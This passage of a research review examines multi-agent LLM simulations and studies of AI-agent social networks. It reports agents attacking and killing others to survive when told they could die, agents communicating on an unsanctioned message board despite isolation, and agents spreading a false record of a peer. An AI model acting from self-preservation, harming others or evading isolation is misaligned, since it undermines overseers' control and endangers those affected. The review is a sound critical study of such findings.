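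Deleting the paragraph cut the number of records per agent by more than half. This may be partly because the paragraph mentioned records, telling agents there were "artifact effects" to discover. Agents without it still built on one another's work. The longest chain in which each record drew on an earlier one averaged 152 records, compared with 175 in the core setting. The paragraph therefore led agents to write more, but it wasn't necessary for a written culture to accumulate.

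With the creative prompt, the average population survived for barely more than one lifetime. An agent that never gains energy dies by step 50, so some agents must have eaten or received gifts, and the larger problem was probably that agents had too few children. The prompt asked for a balance between survival and creative expression, and it stated the same rules about death. Agents may have neglected both the balance and the rules because the rest of the paragraph was about creating things and taking risks. A stated goal can therefore outweigh a consequence that agents know is fatal.

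Deleting the experimenter's goals doesn't keep an agent's prompt free of goals for long, because other agents can also supply them. When an agent steps on a record left by another agent, the text enters its prompt. Late in one run, agents left records ordering all beings to report to a command hub, and others replied with manifestos urging everyone to seek their own goals.

Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) announced that anyone could add an agent to the public version of this world. Cognizant (2026) then described how its experimenters planted a satirical scripture there, with six commandments about ranking well with language models, and how it became an ethical framework for the population. There was no comparison world without the scripture, so this is only anecdotal evidence.

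### What the food and memory settings can show

Populations in the abundance setting lasted a quarter as long as those in the core setting, but the two settings differed in both food and memory. The fairest comparison is with the long-memory setting, which had the same 20-step history as the abundance setting but scarce food.

| | Scarce food | Abundant food |
|---|---|---|
| Last step visible | 1,671 steps | Not tested |
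| Last 20 steps visible | 755 steps | 419 steps |

More than two thirds of the drop from 1,671 to 419 occurred when only the history changed. Abundant food was associated with a further drop among agents with a long history, but might have helped agents with a short one. The abundance setting also spread the food evenly, so even the lower row doesn't separate the effect of the amount of food from the effect of its location.

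The researchers say the longer history overloaded the agents. This is plausible for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they didn't test it by adding irrelevant text of the same length. They also conclude that longer memory didn't improve cultural development, but their results are mixed. Agents with a long history wrote fewer records, yet the longest chains averaged 200 records, more than in the core setting and in less than half the time. These agents also gave away energy more often, whereas longer memory often made agents less generous in repeated games. Every agent kept its own note from the previous step, so no setting removed memory altogether.

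Populations with unreadable records lasted longest, so being able to read records was not necessary for survival. It may even have been a distraction, since picking up or editing a record takes a turn and every turn uses a unit of energy. However, five runs per setting are few for outcomes that vary this much. The 3,000-step limit may also make the difference look smaller than it is, because it ends the runs of the longest-lived populations early.

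The counts of records per agent have a similar weakness. An agent that starves at step 40 has less time to write than one that survives to step 100, so a setting that kills agents early will lower the count even if they are just as likely to write at each step.

### What the groups did

The figures for group behaviour are counts of the tags that Claude models applied to the logs, adjusted for the number of agents. Some tags, such as "punishment", require a guess about why one agent took energy from another.

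Agents shared energy in every setting, and hostile acts were rare. Sharing therefore did not require the closing paragraph, the personality traits, readable records or scarce food. The researchers suggest that sharing partly reflects the cooperative bias that developers train into such models.

Groups with unreadable records had the lowest rates of collective memory (0.547) and division of labour (0.213), but the highest rate of cultural norms (0.63). The lower rate of division of labour is evidence that readable records contribute to it, but not that they are necessary, since agents could still assign jobs by talking.

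The experimenters' program had also assigned the agents personality traits, which gave them a ready-made way to tell one another apart and supplied some of the basis for these jobs. In several runs, agents wrote guides that matched tasks to traits, advising those high in openness to explore and conscientious ones to optimise routes. Runs without traits could show how much the division of labour depended on them.

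The settings also differed in their social networks. Populations with unreadable records formed 16.6 communities on average, and only 5% of all possible pairs of agents had interacted, compared with 15% in the abundance setting. *TerraLingua* interprets the lower figure as a sign that groups fragment when they can't share records.

The length of the runs could explain much of this difference, because the researchers built one network for each run, including agents that never lived at the same time. Suppose exactly 20 agents are alive at any time, each generation is replaced all at once, and everyone meets everyone in their own generation. After four generations, each agent has met 19 of the other 79, or 24%. After 20 generations, each has met 19 of the other 399, or about 5%, even though agents are just as sociable as before. The researchers suggest that charging for records encouraged agents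 to collaborate across communities. But populations in that setting died out quickly, which could also explain why they formed only four communities.

Groups in the abundance setting had the most aggression (0.33) and the most displays of dominance (0.367). The researchers conclude that plentiful food led agents to defend territory, while moderate scarcity encouraged them to coordinate. But when the model tagged agents one by one, aggression was higher in the setting with unreadable records, where food was scarce (0.12), than in the abundance setting (0.093). Scarcity has no consistent effect in these results, and the effect of abundance can't be isolated because that setting also had a longer history.

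### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, created much harsher scarcity. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid and had no stated goal, but the prompt included the rules that agents die if their energy drops below zero and that they can "attack and kill" others for their energy.

The researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still costs one unit per step, so two peaceful agents last about 20 steps. If one immediately kills the other, it has nearly 40 units and can last about twice as long. This only postponed its death, since no food ever appeared, but the agents could see just a small area and couldn't know there was no food to find.

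The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared. The percentage after each arrow is for trials in which the prompt also told the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 → 17 | 0 → 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 → 0 | 83 → 100 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
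| GPT-4o-mini | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 → 0 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

All eight models faced the same threat of death, but five never attacked. The threat was therefore not sufficient for aggression, and some difference between the models must explain why only some attacked. Size doesn't seem to explain it. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked.

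They also suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked much less when it was told that this was a game. The evidence for this is thin. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials when it wasn't told this was a game and in one when it was. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if telling it made no difference. Even if the effect is real, the model might be continuing a grim survival story when it isn't told and a friendly game when it is.

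Another experiment tested whether single agents would pursue a stated goal when doing so threatened their survival. The agents were told to fetch treasure to the north, and in some trials the route crossed a poison zone that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always complied.

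Refusing doesn't necessarily mean that an agent valued its life above the task. The three models that always complied advanced 6.7 cells on average when there was poison and about 13 or 14 when there wasn't, although the treasure was in the same place. The poison probably killed them on the way, so even an agent that cared only about treasure would have had good reason to refuse.

The same models behaved differently in a larger world with food and up to 60 agents. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little. This suggests that scarcity made GPT-4o more aggressive, but the larger world also had more agents and let them use energy to reproduce.

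### A bar that nobody told them to visit

Agents can form groups without any threat to their survival. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts a classic puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when less than 60% of the town turns up. Twenty GPT-4o agents started at random positions on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. They could move and talk to others nearby. The prompt described the bar but gave them no task. The agents had no energy level, could not die and received no score.

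Agents inside the bar found out whether it was comfortable or crowded, and it counted as crowded once it held 12 agents. In all ten runs, attendance rose to 12 and then settled slightly above that.

When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, agents entered separately, whereas agents going to the bar usually gathered into a group first. The program treated the two places identically, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about bars and libraries. This is good evidence that trained tendencies can shape collective behaviour without a goal or a material consequence. However, agents also went to the library without being told to, so they may have gone to the bar as much because it was the only landmark in the prompt as because of its association with drinking.

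Crowding affected the agents' behaviour even though the only penalty was a sentence saying that the bar was not comfortable. Agents inside the bar chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded.

Agents outside the bar stayed where they were 39.0% of the time when it was uncrowded and 81.2% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for space. But agents outside received no information from the program about whether the bar was crowded and couldn't talk to anyone inside, so they could find out only from agents that had come out. Timing may be a better explanation, because the bar became crowded later in the run, when many of the agents still outside had already formed groups and settled down to talk.

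The agents also developed simple social patterns. Hashtags such as "#collaboration" spread between groups, and in one run a single agent repeatedly left the bar to make room for others. Neither a stated goal nor survival pressure was necessary for these patterns. But they are much simpler than a lasting division of labour or a rule that agents enforce.

### Survival as an explicit motive

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues built the need to survive into both the prompt and the simulated world. They wanted to see whether agents would behave as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued people do, escaping a war of all against all by submitting to a ruler. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo each ate one unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could either resist or concede and become the robber's subordinate.

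All four baseline runs ended with every agent under a single ruler. In the run described in most detail, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first. After the last agent submitted on day 21, robbery declined, while farming and trade increased.

It is unclear how scarce food was. Each agent ate one unit of food a day, and a day's farming produced food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with one unit of land would harvest an average of 0.5 units a day and starve if it only farmed. With 10 units of land, it would average 5 units a day, five times what it ate.

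Dai and colleagues give both 1 and 10 units as the amount of land each agent starts with. In one published memory, an agent offers to trade two units of land on the first day and later harvests 2.8 units of food without having gained any land, which would be impossible if it had started with one unit. If agents started with 10, most of the early robbery happened when farming would have fed everyone.

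The prompt is a more likely cause of the robbery. It described the agents as self-centred and unrestrained by ethics, and robbery as a way to gain food and status. It also included the rule that an agent with less than one unit of food would rob as its next action. No agent donated anything in any run, whereas *TerraLingua* agents shared energy in every setting. The models differ too, but the instruction to be self-centred is the obvious explanation for the lack of donations.

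The rules also favoured a single ruler. The prompt described conceding as a permanent contract. If no agent ever regains its independence, the number of independent agents can fall but never rise, and further concessions remain possible until only one is left. The rules left open whether agents would concede at all, and how soon.

Changing the model's sampling settings could prevent agents from uniting under a ruler. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable words, agents did nothing but rob and resist. With memory cut to a single day, agents took more than 90 days on average to unite, and in some cases apparently never did. Memory mattered partly because the instructions told agents to concede only after losing many times to the same robber.

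Dai and colleagues ran three simulations for each variation, but never removed the survival motive. Their results show that self-interested agents can end up with a ruler under these rules, but not whether the survival motive is necessary for this to happen.

### Needing what others produce

Agents can also be rewarded for depending on one another. In a study by Ji and colleagues, 18 agents each needed three goods, and an agent's satisfaction was limited by whichever good it had least of. The study compared agents that were similarly able to produce all three goods with groups that each specialised in one. Each version was run five times with DeepSeek-V3.

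Suppose an agent can produce three units a day. If it can make all three goods, it makes one unit of each and has a satisfaction of 1. If it can only make grain, it has three units of grain and none of the other goods, so its satisfaction is 0. Three agents with different specialities can pool their output and each have a satisfaction of 1. The more one-sided agents' skills are, the more they gain from belonging to a community that includes agents with different skills.

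A stable division of labour appeared in both versions. Its score levelled off at 0.972 when agents had similar skills and, sooner, at 0.985 when they had specialised ones. Agents therefore did not need complementary skills to settle into stable jobs, although the similar scores are a poor guide to how the two societies differed.

The pattern of relationships is more informative. When agents had similar skills, 34.2% of work proposals stayed within a family, compared with about 20% expected from random pairing. Ji and colleagues describe the society with specialised skills as held together more by mutual dependence and less by kinship. After a bad round, agents with strong ties stayed in their community while those with weak ties withdrew, and this difference was larger in the specialised society.

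These results suggest that the production system influenced the kind of social order that developed. But the experimenters had already supplied much of that order. They assigned the families and skills, and had the program pool each community's goods. They also let agents discuss work only within communities based on closeness, so it was to be expected that agents would work mostly with those they were close to.

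Some agents gained authority without robbery or forced submission. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. In both versions, authority was strongly associated with making many proposals, while an agent's accumulated satisfaction had no reliable effect of its own. Agents that propose more have more chances to be followed, so this may be a weak form of authority, but it didn't require a struggle for survival.

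### Would stronger drives help?

Ahn and colleagues think the lack of innate drives in their *Project Sid* villagers limits social development. A villager that never feels hungry, curious or lonely has little reason to change anything once its immediate task is done. The experimenters told the agents to help build an efficient village, but an agent given that instruction may do only what it suggests.

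Language-model agents may have some drives of their own. GPT-4o agents went to a bar without being told to, and Claude-3.5-Haiku agents gave away energy when they had almost none left. But these tendencies vary between models, and a single word in the prompt can change them. They may be too weak or inconsistent to sustain a long project, which would fit Ahn and colleagues' view.

Adding a drive can also make a society less stable or less varied. With the creative prompt in *TerraLingua*, each agent wrote nearly twice as many records as in the core setting, but the populations soon died out. In *Artificial Leviathan*, under some sampling settings, a strong drive for food and status led agents only to rob and resist. The effect seems to depend on whether the drive rewards behaviour that keeps the society going, and both of these drives could work against that.

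The best evidence for Ahn and colleagues comes from *TerraLingua*, where agents faced hunger and death and developed the richest social life among these experiments, writing manifestos and survival guides over many generations. But those agents also had shared records, children and far more time than the bar-goers. All eight settings kept the rules about hunger and death, so we can't tell from them whether survival pressure was necessary. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same world with agents that can't starve, but still replace them after 100 steps to keep population turnover similar.

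## Contact, reputation and population size

Goals and memory shape a society only through its agents' interactions, which the experimenter usually arranges. Experiments can differ in whether two agents meet once or every round, whether agents know a stranger's past conduct, and whether anyone enforces their promises. Collective behaviour might depend on any of these conditions, or putting many agents together might be enough.

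### What changes as a population grows

Suppose the agents in a population pair off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects alone earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. Another round follows with probability δ. Agents remember who has defected on them, defect against those agents from then on, and cooperate with everyone else.

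Defecting on a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point whenever the two meet again. With n agents, a given pair meets in any round with probability 1/(n − 1), so the expected loss is

(δ + δ² + δ³ + …)/(n − 1) = δ/((1 − δ)(n − 1))

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when n − 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the threat deters defection in populations of up to 10. If δ is 0.99, it does so in populations of up to 100.

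If agents can also see what a stranger has done to others, everyone can punish a defector. The defector then loses 1 point in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain when δ is at least 0.5, however large the population is. Public knowledge of past conduct can therefore replace repeated meetings, at least for agents that use it well. An enforceable agreement can replace both, because it works even if two agents meet only once.

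Population size should matter less when agents have no incentive to defect, as in the naming game, where populations of up to 200 agents have settled on a shared word. Cooperation does not require a large population either, since five agents were enough to sustain the fishery in GovSim.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in *CoopEval*, using the same four social dilemmas as *The Memory Curse*. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation arrangement, where partners had to change.

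With **repetition**, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round.

With **reputation**, agents got new partners at random every round and saw what each partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller record also covered the past actions of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' own partners.

With **mediation**, agents played only once. Each agent first proposed what a mediator should play for the agents that delegated to it. The agents voted on the proposals, and then each chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or play for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting,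 so an agent never does worse by delegating.

With **contracts**, agents also played once. Each agent proposed a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents then voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay its partner 2 points. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 point because the two payments cancel out, while cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

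Tewolde and colleagues report average earnings on a scale from 0% for universal defection to 100% for universal cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the cooperation rate, because each extra cooperator adds the same amount to total earnings. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the proceeds. The score there reflects only the share of first players that invested, because the pair earns 20 points in total with the investment and 8 without it, whatever the second player does. In the traveller's dilemma, the score depends only on the lower of the two claims.

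| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Selfishly instructed agents on these models therefore seem to need one of the arrangements to cooperate, but not a particular one, since repetition, mediation and contracts each raised the average above 50%. Mackie described this structure, in which several different sets of conditions can produce the same result.

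Mediation and contracts did best, but the agents only had to write a workable rule and agree to it. The program enforced the rule, so these results don't show that agents can build an enforcement system themselves. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often failed to delegate to the mediator, which made mediation less effective.

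A contract can raise the total payoff but divide it unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied greatly between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Repetition worked much better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, although selfish agents need at least a 0.5 chance of another round to sustain cooperation in either game. The number of players may explain this. In a group of three, an agent can't withhold its contribution from a free-rider without also hurting the third player, and a larger group is more likely to include an uncooperative model.

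The mix of models also seems to matter a great deal. Tewolde and colleagues used the recorded earnings to calculate what would happen if the share of the highest-earning models gradually increased over 1,000 steps. The average score rose from 59% to 99% with repetition and to about 100% with mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% with no mechanism. The agents did not learn, so these changes came only from the mix of models. The result shows that some models cooperate almost fully with one another when they meet repeatedly, so repetition may be nearly sufficient for cooperation among them, though not in the original mixture.

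### Why reputation did worse than repetition

Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation, like repetition, can sustain cooperation among rational agents if further rounds are likely enough and the record goes back far enough. Their settings met these conditions, so the problem was probably how the models used the record.

In the first round with reputation, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveller's dilemma 50% to 100% of the time. Two agents that stay together can recover from such a start by experimenting with cooperation, but an agent that keeps changing partners has to persuade each new one to cooperate, and each can see its early defections. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

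Retaliation also damages the record of the agent that retaliates. Suppose six agents pair off at random each round, and one always defects. Each of the others meets it in one round out of five, so the chance of having met it in the last three rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the others defect against it in self-defence, about half of them have a defection on their record at any time. Strangers may then punish them by defecting, which puts a defection on the strangers' records too. Tewolde and colleagues similarly suggest that a few uncooperative agents could leave everyone worse off.

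The fuller record lowered the score in all four games, though only slightly in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma, even though it gives agents more information about who provoked whom. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra information, or the way the prompt presents it, does more harm than good. When agents had reputation information, 58% of their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions or strategies.

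The agents didn't reliably reward good conduct either. In the reputation games, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history yet. However, partners lacked a history only in the first round, so this compares the first round with later ones. By the later rounds, the agents had met some defectors, and a partner that cooperated last time may also have defected in the two rounds before that. An experimenter could test whether agents prefer strangers to proven cooperators by adding newcomers halfway through a game.

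Tewolde and colleagues were also puzzled that reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely. A good reputation is worth more in a longer game, yet cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. The scoring may explain part of this drop. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it, so later rounds counted less. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at 0.7, but no more than about a third at 0.9. If cooperation declines during a game, the score will be lower at 0.9 even if the agents behave identically.

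Reputation did best in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator but risky with anyone else. Agents averaged 4.96 points with the simpler reputation record, 4.79 with repetition and 3.67 with no mechanism. Changing partners therefore didn't prevent cooperation when nobody could gain by exploiting a cooperator.

Collective behaviour can also emerge without repeated contact when there is something to gain. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, no two agents met twice, yet some populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became very generous. But each of those populations ran on a single model, and new agents could read strategies that had succeeded.

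### Millions of accounts, little influence

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when thousands of agents simply talk. It studies Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook had more than two million registered agents. The data cover the network's first 12 days, up to 8 February 2026, and include 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents and about 1.8 million comments.

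Li and colleagues define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. To measure it, they converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two posts were.

In one test of whether agents learn from votes, the researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches of ten and picked out the most and least popular 30% in each batch. If agents learn from votes, each agent's next batch should move towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. On average it did neither, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

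Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. They compared that post with the agent's own 20 posts before the comment and 20 posts after it, and measured influence as the change in average similarity. A rise from 0.30 to 0.35, for example, would be an influence of 0.05. They ran the same calculation with random posts from the same day, in case the whole site was changing topic. The average influence was about zero for both the commented-on posts and the random ones.

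The site as a whole didn't converge either. Its average topic settled within days, but individual posts remained very different from one another, and agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it. A few agents attracted unusual attention on any given day, but the agents changed from one day to the next. The researchers also published 45 posts asking who or what was influential on Moltbook. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which conflicted with each other.

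These results are good evidence that population size and contact were not sufficient for this kind of adaptation, because Moltbook had plenty of both. One clear counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency, even without an experiment.

These findings do not rule out influence between agents, however. The test of comments covers only agents that wrote at least 40 posts in 12 days, and it ignores changes in how they comment. The researchers also first removed posts that appeared verbatim more than 1,000 times. Those may have been spam, but mass copying is also an extreme form of convergence. Li and colleagues also describe a token-minting scheme that appeared spontaneously in thousands of posts, so some coordination occurred when there was an incentive. In controlled experiments, agents have also picked up cheating from one another.

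### Did Moltbook need a shared memory?

In *Emergent Socialization in AI Agent Society*, Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable structure and consensus to "the absence of shared social memory". An online summary of the study makes the stronger claim that shared memory is essential. The study can't support either claim because it didn't compare similar populations with and without shared memory. At most, it shows that consensus was absent in one population that supposedly lacked shared memory.

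Without that comparison, many other explanations fit the result equally well. The agents may have had no reason to respond to votes, or may not have seen them when writing their next posts. Their initial prompts may have fixed their topics, as Li and colleagues suggest. Twelve days may also have been too short.

Moltbook may in fact have had a shared memory, since its posts were a public record that agents could read and add to. Li and colleagues infer that it had none mainly because the agents failed to agree on influential figures, but that failure is one of the things the missing memory is supposed to explain. The 45 test posts are also weak evidence of what agents knew, because most agents probably never saw them. Only a third of the test posts got a comment, compared with 81% of all posts on the site.

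An experimenter could include a summary of past events in every prompt for half the communities on such a network, and an equally long but unrelated text for the other half. *TerraLingua* came closer to this kind of test by making shared records unreadable, and its agents still developed norms.

### Agents that grew more alike

Findings from an older network seem to contradict those from Moltbook. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, over about a year from April 2023. Most agents started with a written backstory, and each had a memory of its own posts and actions. The agents chose whom to follow.

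The agents showed homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. They were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random outsiders. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents when they first connected, so the similarity within communities didn't come only from connected agents growing alike.

Hashemi and Macy also found signs of social influence. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold over a year of connection, including among the 4,805 agents without backstories. Agents' posts became less like their backstories over time. Knowing the posts and opinions of an agent's neighbours raised the accuracy of predicting its political leaning from an F1 score of 64 to 69.

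The rise in similarity has other possible causes. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers nearly the same period on Chirper.ai, mentions that agents ran on a pool of different models. If the site changed that pool during the year, all its agents might have begun writing more alike, whether or not they were connected. Hashemi and Macy found that the posts became easier for software to recognise as AI-generated over time. They suggest that agents reinforced one another's style, but a change of models could have the same effect. Pairs that stay connected for a year may also differ in other ways from pairs that don't.

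Comparing connected with unconnected pairs over the same months would help separate influence from a site-wide change. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal, and say that establishing the mechanism would take an experiment or something close to one.

The two studies measured different things. The Moltbook study didn't test for homophily, which concerns whom agents choose to connect with. Both studies looked for influence, but the Moltbook study measured the effect of votes or a single comment on the next 10 or 20 posts, while the Chirper.ai study measured gradual change between agents that stayed connected for months. The Moltbook comparison with random posts was meant to remove the effect of site-wide changes, and such changes may account for some of the rise on Chirper.ai. But 12 days of Moltbook data could easily miss influence that takes months.

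Both findings could therefore be correct. Running the Moltbook tests on the Chirper.ai data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. If the influence on Chirper.ai is real, it arose among agents with private memories and a public feed, which is roughly what Moltbook's agents had. Influence would then not require a special shared memory, though consensus about who matters still might.

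### A field site with a longer history

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, allows a closer look at a much smaller group. Its agents run on different models, share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising an event or raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer with internet access. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents have run every weekday since April 2025, usually with a new goal each week. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember, and it keeps these notes between goals. It can also search the group's history.

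Such a long record can reveal problems that short experiments miss. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed that the agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them, and relearned lessons they had already written down. So having shared notes was not enough for the group to use them.

Kozobarich also describes how a false reputation can form. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Agents that write their own records of one another may face a harder problem than those in the *CoopEval* games, where the program kept an accurate record of every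 move.

Observing the Village can suggest explanations like this, but it can't isolate them. The Village began with four agents, had more than 15 when Binksmith described it and 27 by the time of Kozobarich's account. The models, goals and daily running time changed too. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 19 models and 16 goals in the first nine months. We therefore can't tell whether size contributed to any improvement in cooperation since the start. Comparing the two chat rooms doesn't help either, because the organisers put the most capable models in one and the rest in the other. Randomly assigning agents to rooms of different sizes would be a simple way to test the effect of numbers.

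The organisers also can't fully control who interacts with the agents. Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat, and outsiders can still email the agents. Agents can make contact with each other even where developers have tried to prevent it. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

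## Emergent behaviour, or behaviour recalled from training and prompts

The models behind the GovSim agents were probably trained on text about overfishing. Their training text also covers the prisoner's dilemma, experiments on how conventions form, and many other studies of group behaviour. When a population of these agents limits its catch or settles on a shared word, it may be reproducing a result from that text. A prompt that describes the behaviour the experimenter hopes to observe can have a similar effect.

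Recall can also make memory and contact look unnecessary for a convention, because the agents may already share a favourite word.

Agents might recall an outcome from their models' training text, such as which word wins, and act it out whatever their partners do, in which case interaction is unnecessary. Or they might recall a general rule, such as repeating a choice that worked, and apply it to what their partners do, so the result still depends on who meets whom. Much of the dispute over the best-known example comes from failing to distinguish these two possibilities.

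### One round of the naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play the naming game. In the standard setting, 24 agents chose from ten letters.

The program picks two agents at random and prompts each one separately. The prompt describes a game between two players and lists the letters in a fresh random order. If both choose the same letter, each gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points and to think step by step. It doesn't mention a population or a change of partners.

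The prompt also contains the agent's last five interactions, including both players' choices, the points and a running total. Suppose two agents with empty memories choose Q and M. Both lose 50 points, and the program adds the mismatch to both memories. Each agent will probably meet a different partner next, with a different history. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the population.

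Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models with about 70 billion parameters each, mostly with 20 to 40 runs per model. Agents rarely matched at first, but most were soon choosing the same letter. Measured in rounds of the whole population, this happened by round 15 for every model except Llama-2, and groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

In one variant, agents could choose any letter of the alphabet. They overwhelmingly chose A even with an empty memory, so populations always settled on it and needed hardly any interaction to do so. The ten letters in the standard setting did not include A, so agreement there is harder to explain by a shared first choice.

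### A preference that appears with experience

Some of the ten letters still won more often than others. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2, this happened even though agents with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. After one encounter, it repeated its letter if the two had matched and switched to its partner's letter if they had not, at least 95% of the time.

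After two encounters, the model began to treat the letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout that history, the agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference between the letters would have chosen it 84.8% of the time. The chance of choosing M averaged 56.3% over the eight most likely histories. Agents then meet M more often, which makes them more likely to use it themselves.

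A single agent shown the right history already favours M, so the bias comes from the model, and interaction produces the histories that reveal it. Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only while their memories are empty.

Researchers can therefore predict a population's behaviour from the responses of single agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) does this with response probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted from four models for every possible memory. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes how Flint and colleagues used such probabilities to simulate larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model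 and the pair of words. So in a large enough population, the model determines which word wins, although the agents may still have to interact to agree on it.

Chance also matters below the threshold. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses populations of 24 GPT-4o agents to examine when consensus reflects chance and when it reflects a systematic bias. According to the paper, this depends on population size, how much agents can communicate, and how strongly they adapt.

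### Agents that never change their word

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other.

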